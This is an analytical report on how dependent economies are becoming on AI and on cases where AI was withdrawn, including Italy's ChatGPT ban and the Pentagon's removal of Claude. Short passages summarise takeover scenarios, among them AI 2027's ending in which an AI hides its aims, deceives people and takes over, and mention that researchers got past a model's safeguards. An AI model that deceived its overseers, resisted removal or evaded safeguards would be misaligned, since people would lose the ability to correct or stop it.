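In both of these accounts, AI can become indispensable without trying to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that AI would gain power without seizing it, because a modern army without AI would lose. Kulveit and colleagues say the process need not come from "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". Dependence would build up even if each system did exactly what its owner asked, as companies bought AI to save money and ministries used it to shorten queues.

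Making AI systems more obedient would therefore not solve this problem, and it might speed up adoption, since people are more willing to hand work to a system they trust. It would still help with withdrawal in one way, because an obedient system would not resist removal and could even help people train its replacements.

### Why Barnett stops at "difficult"

Barnett accepts, citing Kulveit and colleagues, that society may come to depend widely on AI. Investors are making restraint harder by putting large sums into data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. The public may also come to like AI for its medical discoveries or companionship, although lost jobs and misuse could turn opinion against it.

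In Barnett's analysis, dependence on AI also makes the public easier for AI companies to win over, and the companies can use their influence to encourage more dependence. Barnett nevertheless rates the companies' influence as "reversible" and dependence as at worst "difficult" to reverse. These ratings make sense, since a frightened public can change its mind and a government can pay to rebuild what it has lost.

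Barnett's rating, though, applies to a halt on training more powerful models, not to full withdrawal. Under such a halt, a hospital could keep its AI note taker. People would mainly lose the improvements they were expecting, so dependence on existing models should be less of an obstacle to a halt than to withdrawal. Barnett does not rate the difficulty of rebuilding a hospital's work without any AI, which would be harder.

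### The timetable in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of rapid change is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Alexander and three others in April 2025. In their scenario, an AI that programs better than any human arrives in March 2027 and speeds up AI research. By August an AI is better than the best human researchers, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States slows down and regains control of its AI. In the other, it races China and spreads superintelligence through its government, army and economy during 2028. Regular users soon feel that losing it would be about as bad as losing their laptop and their best friend together.

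*AI 2027* presented 2027 as a likely year, not a firm prediction, and some of its authors already expected things to take longer. The group has since changed its dates more than once. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. A new model the group released at the end of that year put the full automation of programming about three years later than the previous model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less along the way. In spring 2026, after faster progress than it had expected, the group moved its estimates part of the way back.

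These dates are for what AI can do, and *AI 2027* allows very little time after that for people to build it into their work. A three-year delay would give office B five times as long as it needs to hire its missing workers, but the extra time would help only if its manager started hiring. The racing ending also differs from the other forecasts because its AI hides its aims and wants people to rely on it. People lose the ability to withdraw because the AI deceives them and then takes over, so the story is weak evidence that ordinary commercial dependence would have the same result.

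### Fast, costly or impossible

The forecasts give different degrees of support to three claims that people often conflate: that AI will spread fast, that it will be costly to remove, and that nobody will be able to remove it.

| Source | AI will spread fast | AI will be costly to remove | Removal will become impossible | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | Not about AI | Switching gets harder as a lead grows | No | Mathematical model |
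| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Yes | Yes, more so over time | Yes, without risking collapse | Argument and analogy |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Not required | Firms and states that hold back lose out | Loss of human influence may be permanent | Economic theory, history and extrapolation |
| Barnett | Capabilities are rising fast | Yes, but less than the cost of carrying on | No, "difficult" | One researcher's judgement |
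| *AI 2027* | Yes, within a year or two | Yes, for regular users | In one of two endings, after AI takes over | Scenario and forecasting models |

None of the three claims implies the next. Millions of people could start using a chatbot in a month and give it up just as quickly. A technology can also be very costly but still possible to remove. For example, Spain's railway tracks are a different width from those of most of Europe, and Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting them. Spain has not thought the conversion worth the cost, but it could pay if it had to.

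The claim about cost has the best support of the three. The coal wagons show that an inefficient arrangement can last for decades when its owners cannot coordinate a change, and the model explains why the cost of leaving rises with the number of users. Nobody has shown how strongly this applies to AI. Office work might resemble the coal wagons, or it might be closer to the American railways, where separate companies agreed on a new standard once they had a good reason to.

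The claim that removal will become impossible depends much more on extrapolation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang move from firms that would lose money without AI to a civilisation that would collapse without it, but give no evidence that the first leads to the second. An economy could lose a tenth of its output and still feed everyone. Their conclusion would follow if AI came to run services such as food distribution and power, and nobody was left who could run them without it. That could happen, and ignoring it would be reckless, but it depends on decisions people have not yet made.

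People may not notice when they are near that point. Barnett writes that the field has no clear "points of no return" and advises governments to act early because they may recognise a threshold only after crossing it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as AI's share of national output, its share of major corporate decisions, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. These would show how much influence people were losing. To learn how hard it would be to take the work back, someone would also have to count the people who could still do it and find out how long they would need.

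## How fast and how deeply AI is being built into work

Statistical offices and research groups mostly count how many firms or people have AI. They less often measure how much those firms or people use it, or how much of their work it involves. Very few ask whether employers have dismissed the staff and dropped the procedures that AI could replace, although only this bears directly on how hard it would be to stop using AI. Two offices can use AI equally often, yet one may find it far harder to stop because it no longer has the staff and procedures to work without it.

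### Who has access to AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the broadest source on American firms. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses, from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the consultant Kent Applied, shows that the share of firms that reported using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026.

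Other estimates of adoption are much higher. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census figures with those from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals about generative AI, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks senior executives about their firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds figures from Ramp, which handles companies' spending and can see what they pay for, and from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries.

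| Source | Period | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | 41% | US workers who use generative AI at work |
| Ramp | September 2026 | 55.9% | US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | 78% | US workers whose firm uses AI |
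| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts AI adoption among organisations at 88% and estimates that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years.

Much of the gap between estimates of AI use arises because some surveys count firms and others count people. According to Allen, about 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI.

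In a hypothetical country with ten firms, nine have 10 employees each and don't use AI. The tenth has 910 employees, and 200 of them use AI for 5% of their working hours. A survey of firms would find an adoption rate of 10%. Weighting each firm by its number of employees would give 91%, surveying workers would give 20%, and measuring the share of working hours spent using AI would give 1%. All four figures would be correct, but none would measure how many of the 200 could still do their work without AI.

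Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap between the Census Bureau's figures and what executives report. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used extra questions that the Bureau asked between November 2025 and early 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% after weighting by employment, which is less than half the 78% that executives reported at about the same time. Allen suggests that firms answering the Bureau may mention only substantial uses, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI use to appear efficient. Only about a tenth of businesses answered the extra questions, so those that did may not be typical.

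Changing the wording of a survey question can affect the measured rate of AI use more than a year of growth does. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment*. Among manufacturers, the new wording more than doubled the rate. Joining the two series would show a surge in AI use that was really caused by the change in wording.

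The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI. The rate fell from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with the new term, then rose to 25.0%, so the change does not seem to have confused many firms.

In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026), Ramp argued that its payment records were more reliable than the government's question. The records capture actual purchases, but companies that use a modern spending platform may be quicker to buy AI than others. The records also miss free tools and don't prove that anybody uses the products purchased.

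German surveys also disagree about how many firms use AI. The national statistical office, Destatis, reported in *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that 37% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. The trade association Bitkom put the figure at 57% in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). Nine in ten companies in Bitkom's survey thought they were only at the beginning with AI.

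### How often people use it, and for how much work

Most people with access to AI at work do not use it every day. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 35% of American workers had used generative AI at work in the previous week, but only 12% had used it daily. In the survey of executives, 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and another 29% for one to five hours. These figures are a year old, and daily use had grown by about a third in the year before they were collected.

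Estimates of how much work people do with AI are scarcer. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% that most members of a forecasting panel had expected. "Assisted" can mean anything from checking one paragraph to drafting a whole contract.

Bonney and colleagues found that most firms with AI use it narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Firms were least likely to use AI in distribution, production and sourcing. Workers who used generative AI used it most often for writing or editing.

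This pattern makes withdrawal easier than the adoption rate alone would suggest. A company that loses its marketing tools will have a difficult month, while one that loses the system dispatching its lorries may have empty shelves within days. But the survey counts functions without ranking them by importance. A firm that uses AI only in IT might depend on it completely if nobody can maintain the firm's essential software without AI.

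### Whether employers have let go of the fallback

So far, few firms report cutting jobs because of AI. Tabarrok quotes a Census survey that asked firms how AI had affected their employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.0% of firms said AI had reduced their headcount, 2.3% said it had increased their headcount, and 95.7% reported no change. Two years earlier, when about 5% of firms used AI, 2.6% had reported a decrease and 2.8% an increase. The share reporting any effect fell slightly while adoption rose, although part of that rise is due to the survey's broader question about AI use.

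Most firms that use AI also leave the work with people. In the data that Bonney and colleagues analysed, 66% of these firms used AI only to help workers with their tasks. Of those that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. The European Commission asked small and medium-sized companies about AI and software that helps manage staff. Most users described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

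Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not yet fully perform any job that existed in 2022, "not even translator or customer support associate". If he is right, employers still need people who know part of each job. Those people may know only how to check the AI's output, though, and checking a translation takes less practice than producing one.

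The employment figures are reassuring about the past two years, but they would miss several ways that firms can lose the ability to work without AI. A firm that leaves a few posts unfilled each year may report no change in any six-month period. A new company that has used AI from the start and never hired clerks would also report no change. The survey counts firms, not jobs, so a bank that cuts 5,000 posts appears as one firm. An office can also keep all its staff while they get out of practice at doing the work themselves.

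*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more functions, and spent more on changing their operations around it, were more likely to report job losses. Once the analysis took these factors into account, workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not significantly linked to job losses. This correlation does not prove that AI caused the cuts, but it fits the view that reorganising a firm around AI makes it harder to go back to working without it than letting employees use a chatbot does. An official who wanted to know where withdrawal was becoming hard could start with the firms that had reorganised most.

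SmarterX's summary of the *AI Index* reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, and it mentions a similar pattern in customer service. Higher interest rates and an earlier hiring boom may explain part of the fall. Whatever the cause, hiring fewer young developers now could leave fewer experienced ones in ten years. The number of people able to do the work without AI could therefore shrink even if no firm dismisses anyone.

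Many firms might not know where they would have to remove AI. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that 55% of Finnish firms used AI, up 17 percentage points from 2025. But only 27% of Finnish firms had written down any rules or working practices for AI, according to the longer Finnish version, *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026*. A manager with no record of which letters, prices or schedules come from AI would have to find that out before removing it.

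### Uneven adoption

National averages combine organisations in which nearly everybody uses AI with others that hardly touch it.

| Comparison | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| US firms by size, to October 2026 | 40.7% (250 or more employees) | 21.1% (5–9 employees) |
| Selected US sectors, May 2026 | 39.7% (information) | About 14% (retail) |
| Finnish sectors, spring 2026 | 96% (publishing and information technology) | 32% (construction) |
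| EU countries, 2025 | 42.0% (Denmark) | 5.2% (Romania) |

The American figures come from Willison's analysis of the Census data and from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives the Eurostat figures for EU countries. Adoption across the EU averaged 20.0% in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu. The EU and American averages are not directly comparable because the American survey includes very small firms and the two surveys use different questions.

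AI use also varies widely within sectors. Health care businesses in the United States use AI slightly more than the average firm, but nursing and residential homes use it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Among very large American firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% use AI.

An organisation that uses little AI preserves skills and working methods that others may need later. Its staff still know how to do the work, its forms still suit people, and it can train newcomers. But these skills and methods are useful only to organisations doing similar work. In Finland, 68% of construction firms use no AI, but they could not help a software company that had to stop using it. Only 4% of firms in publishing and information technology use no AI. Many of the other 96% may use it lightly, so more than 4% could still have the skills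 to work without it.

A few critical sectors could come to depend on AI while the national adoption rate stayed low. Suppose a sector contains 2% of a country's firms and 30% of them use AI. If every firm in it adopted AI and got rid of its fallback, the national rate would rise by only 1.4 percentage points. But if the sector handled payments, a shop that had never used AI could not take cards when its bank's systems failed.

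Among American firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% use AI. These firms make up less than 0.4% of all American firms, but if they are of typical size for their group, they employ about 23% of the workforce. That concentration is a risk because a few decisions could remove a lot of expertise. It also makes oversight more practical, since a government could ask its largest banks, hospitals and utilities to show that they can work without AI long before it could inspect millions of small firms.

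### Fast sales and modest productivity gains

AI companies' revenue has grown even faster than adoption. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Expert forecasters with strong track records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. *AI 2027*, which described an unusually fast path, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion that month.

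Revenue shows that customers value AI enough to pay for it, and rising revenue from existing customers would suggest deeper use. But a company that has rebuilt its claims department around AI can look the same in revenue figures as one whose programmers run a lot of experiments. Revenue also excludes the value of free tools. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers got $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they paid for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier. The 2026 figure equals a little over half of one percent of American output. It roughly measures what consumers would lose if these tools vanished, but excludes the losses to businesses and everyone who relies on them.

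The effect on productivity is harder to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Benaich notes that only 37% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey attributed any increase in their organisation's operating profit to AI.

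European figures are somewhat more encouraging. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that higher AI adoption went with higher output per worker, especially where firms used AI to recognise images or automate processes. The analysis controls for lasting differences between the groups it compares, but more productive businesses may also be the ones that can afford AI.

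Slow productivity growth is useful evidence about the fallback. If AI replaces a share *r* of working hours and output stays the same, output per hour rises by

*r* / (1 − *r*).

Replacing 10% of hours would therefore raise productivity by about 11%. Even if AI caused the whole 2.1% rise, it would have replaced only about 2% of hours. Employers may have replaced somewhat more if other changes were lowering productivity at the same time, and replacement could have been much heavier in a few occupations. But large-scale replacement of human workers would be hard to reconcile with so small a rise. Most people whose work AI took over during the year could probably still do it.

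One reason for the modest gains is that AI still falls short on many whole jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models often stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Epoch AI's work is unusually demanding, so a model that fails at it might still do routine office work well. But an employer who has to correct an AI's reports needs to keep people who can write them.

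### Which forecasts have held up

Forecasters have generally underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened, and found that the general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

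The largest forecasting error was in unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though the result still awaits formal validation.

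Forecasts over shorter periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared one-year forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Forecasters also underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. So they could follow the trend for a year but did not expect it to keep accelerating.

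Predictions about the economy have held up better than predictions about capability. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or national output by now, and there has been none. *AI 2027* has also been fairly accurate so far, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario, according to an estimate Todd cites. But most of the scenario's dramatic economic and political changes come later, so its accuracy so far is weak evidence of whether they will happen.

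Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. In late 2025, slightly over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. In spring 2026, firms expected a rate of about 22% by the autumn, and it reached 24.6% by early October, before the Census Bureau changed its survey question.

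These results fit both main views of AI. Capability has improved faster than most people expected, as *AI 2027* predicted, while the wider economy has changed slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They point to the same split in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong.

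### What would change each side's mind

The two sides in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* disagree about the long run but agree more about the next few years. Both expect AI to behave like a normal technology until someone develops "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They expect that, until then, industries will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust AI and build working methods around it. People whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to move to other tasks.

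Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. But neither would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They reasoned that rare errors are hard to eliminate, so a system can do well on average and still fail in ways no travel agent would. Such failures give employers a reason to keep people who can take over.

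One prediction shared by both sides has already partly failed. They expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would be unable to make new scientific discoveries independently. People still do most jobs, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Mathematics may be a special case, since a proof is easier to check than a business plan and can be finished without waiting for customers, regulators or a delivery.

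Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade after the statement. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than by a small amount. This test is clear and fair, but it comes late, because employers might already have lost much of their fallback by the time strong AGI was in wide use.

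They also plan to provide an earlier warning by turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system for detecting when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. If agents passed that threshold and the field still changed slowly, that would support their claim about outside obstacles. If the field changed within months, that would cast doubt on it.

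In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* writers name no single result that would make them give up their view. They do treat some tests of AI research skills as important evidence of how soon AI could automate that research. By the time of the statement, events and a better forecasting model had led three of them to push back their median dates for strong AGI, from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035 and from 2031 to 2033. They would presumably push them back further if AI got better at research tests for a long time without speeding up research.

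The two sides said they were still working together on measures that could show in advance which of their predicted futures is more likely. Adoption rates alone are unlikely to show this, since both sides expect AI to spread. A better measure would be how much work organisations hand over once AI can do it reliably, and how quickly.

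## What happened when AI was taken away

Surveys of AI use cannot show how well people would cope without it. Since 2023, people have lost access to AI systems they were using because of regulators, politicians and technical faults, and economists have measured some of the effects. Most of these people lost one company's product and could switch to another's, so their experience is good evidence about how hard it is to change supplier, but much weaker evidence about doing without AI.

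### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks, and nobody had time to prepare. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so researchers could compare similar programmers with and without the chatbot.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Austria, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the Italians' releases of finished software fell by about half. Releases then recovered, and the Italians' total activity on the site showed no systematic change. They seem to have kept working but finished less for a few days.

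Some of the recovery may have come from people getting around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a rise in new users of Tor, software that hides a user's location. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) takes this as a sign of high demand for the chatbot. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, shows that Google searches for "VPN", another way to hide one's location, also rose and then fell back when the ban ended.

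*Beyond Code* found that Italian programmers' output dropped by 8.7% immediately after Italy banned ChatGPT. Novices' output dropped by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. But in a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. Because the findings conflict on whether beginners lost or gained, the ban is poor evidence about who depends most on AI.

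The ban also covered only one product. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, and Claude and Google's Bard had come out a few weeks earlier. Even so, Italian developers complained online about losing ChatGPT, which four months after its release had become "an essential part of [their] daily routine".

The 8.7% is an average that includes programmers who never used ChatGPT and others who got round the ban. Write *u* for the share of programmers who used ChatGPT, *a* for the share of those users who had no AI during the ban, and *d* for the fall in each of those people's output. If nobody else's output changed, the average loss is

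*u* × *a* × *d*.

A small average loss could conceal a severe one among the people who relied on ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* has no data on which individuals got round the ban, so the shares in this example are guesses. If 30% of programmers used ChatGPT and the ban left two-thirds of them without any AI, an average loss of 8.7% across all programmers would mean that each of those people produced 43.5% less.

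### Outages and the software that kept running

AI services also fail by accident. *AIDA* (2026) records 5,868 incidents at 30 providers and uses them to study programmers who write bots that trade on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. A bot might buy a token on one exchange and immediately sell it for slightly more on another. Generative AI has made such software cheaper to write, and the number of addresses trading this way quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026.

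During hours when OpenAI's services were down, operators on Base, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, launched 24% fewer new programs than usual, with a plausible range from 1% to 41%. Two days after an eight-hour failure at OpenAI or Anthropic, 12% fewer operators launched new trading bots, presumably because code takes a day or two to go from first draft to use. Existing bots kept trading as before.

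These traders used AI to write software that then ran without it. A firm in that position could suddenly lose its AI and still serve its customers, although it would gradually fall behind on repairs and improvements. A firm that uses AI to answer each customer's question would see its service disrupted immediately.

The study is a limited test of what happens when people lose access to AI. An outage at one company leaves rival services running, so some programmers could have switched within minutes. Others may have waited because they expected the service to return the same day.

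An outage is also easier to recover from than a permanent withdrawal because the AI comes back and can help clear the backlog. If office B, the invented office with 30 workers and 1,000 cases a day, lost its AI for one day, 700 cases would wait, and the AI might get through them the following night. If the office lost its AI permanently, the backlog would reach 84,000 cases over the 210 days it would take to hire enough people. Multiplying the one-day loss by 210 gives 147,000, which is too high because the new workers would start reducing the daily shortfall after the first month. So the effects of a withdrawal can't be estimated from an outage without knowing how people would respond.

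### Two models that vanished for 18 days

In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models because it thought them dangerous. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards on one of them, the new Claude Fable 5, which let them use it to find software flaws that an attacker might exploit. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the Commerce Department on 12 June blocked foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to take both models down immediately for all users.

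Fable 5 returned on 30 June. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 at the same time, but only to selected American organisations that the government had approved.

This resembles the shutdown described in many safety plans, where officials see a danger and the system is turned off at once. It went smoothly partly because Anthropic controlled access to the models and could cut off every customer. It also helped that the models had been out for only a few days, so nobody had reorganised a department around them, and that customers could use other AI in the meantime. Collingridge expected technologies to be easy to control early on, and this was about as early as control can come after a public release. The episode is strong evidence that a government can stop a new model, but almost no evidence of how disruptive it would be to stop one that companies had relied on for five years.

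### The order to stop using Claude

The United States government had already begun a slower removal of Anthropic's products from its own offices. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

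| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with six months for those such as the Pentagon |
| 5 March | The Pentagon gives its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| 26 March | A federal judge in San Francisco suspends the president's order and the Pentagon's measures under one law |
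| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a Pentagon ban under another law |
| 27 August | The San Francisco judge rules against the measures she had suspended |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other ban by two votes to one |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

The San Francisco judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The judges in Washington thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat a company with such restrictions as a supply-chain risk, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's page on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

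Many civilian agencies cut off Claude within a week. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended it on the day of the president's order, and the government's personnel office blocked it "effective immediately". Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. Managers at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools.

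Some agencies had to work out what they were losing as they went along. On 2 March, three days after the order to stop, the Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI. This is one of the few responses in which people stopped work, at least for a time, rather than switching to another model. The length of the delay is not in the court record.

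The judge suspended the civilian removal after less than four weeks, too soon for it to test much. Some agencies then bought Claude again or kept asking for it. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders in May and July, and the Department of Energy's top IT official said that "everybody wants" Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The government's offer of Claude at $1 per user ran until the end of October, as Will (2026) noted in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Agencies could evidently drop Claude in days and start using it again almost as easily.

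### Seven months to change supplier

The Pentagon had more to remove, because it used Claude to analyse intelligence through Maven, a data system run by Palantir, and other suppliers had built Claude into their own products. The March court order suspended the president's instruction but left the Pentagon free to choose other AI companies, so the changeover continued.

Military use of Claude continued during the six-month phase-out, which allowed for it. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, relayed reports in early March that American forces had used Claude in operations connected with the war in Iran. Officials presumably wanted a phase-out because replacing an analyst's software is riskier during a war than at a quieter time.

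Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's research and engineering, estimated that by 10 September, nine days after the 180-day deadline, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work on its classified systems to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He said that the work on Maven had moved months before. On 5 October, 220 days after the president's order, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

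That is slightly longer than the seven months office B would need to hire 70 people, and the Pentagon was only replacing one AI with another. The Pentagon also had money, competing suppliers who wanted the business, and a company that had repeatedly offered to help with the move, all of which a government might lack in an emergency.

Michael said the changeover had "been great", and that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. But he had helped to bring about the ban, which gave him an incentive to say this, and he gave no measurements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. That official blamed the Pentagon's own AI portal, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, rather than the replacement models. Neither remark reliably shows what the Pentagon lost.

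Companies that sell to the government also had to adjust. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quoted an investor in defence start-ups as saying that ten of the firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it with another service. Trade associations told the court that members faced terminated contracts and disrupted workflows, and that some would have to re-engineer their products. The associations were arguing against the ban, which may have affected how they described its effects, but the re-engineering is plausible because a company that had used Claude to help build a product would have to establish which parts the ban covered.

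While the Pentagon was removing Claude, it added ChatGPT and Grok to its AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. One official Vincent interviewed in September refused to look at any work that staff had not put through AI at least once. The Pentagon may well have relied on AI more at the end of the year than when it began removing Claude.

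### Who was able to turn it off

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from everyone in June, but it could not withdraw the Claude models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The company told the San Francisco court that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Only the Pentagon or its contractors could remove those models.

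Whether a supplier can switch off an AI system therefore depends on where the system runs. A customer with its own copy is safer if the supplier goes bankrupt or changes its terms. But if the developer found a dangerous fault in the model, it could only warn such customers.

Officials were worried about losing AI suddenly. The Washington judges repeated Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This was an argument in a lawsuit, and the record in San Francisco gives little reason to think Anthropic could have caused such a shutdown. Still, the defence department acknowledged some dependence on AI by expressing a fear of losing it during an operation.

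### The cases side by side

The cases differ in how long people had used the AI and what they could use in its place. Nobody directly tested whether people could still do the work, so the judgements about that are inferences.

| Who lost what | How long they had used it | Other AI available | Could still do the work without AI | Time to recover or replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian programmers, ChatGPT | Up to 4 months | Yes | Almost certainly | Days for releases; in one study, over 4 weeks after the ban for novices |
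| Blockchain programmers, during outages | Varied | Usually | Unknown | Effects seen up to 2 days later |
| Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A few days | Yes | Yes | Fable 5 returned after 18 days |
| US civilian agencies, Claude | Up to about 2 years | Yes | Probably | Many cut it off within a week; a judge suspended the order after 4 weeks |
| The Pentagon, Claude | About 2 years | Yes | Unknown | About 7 months to replace |

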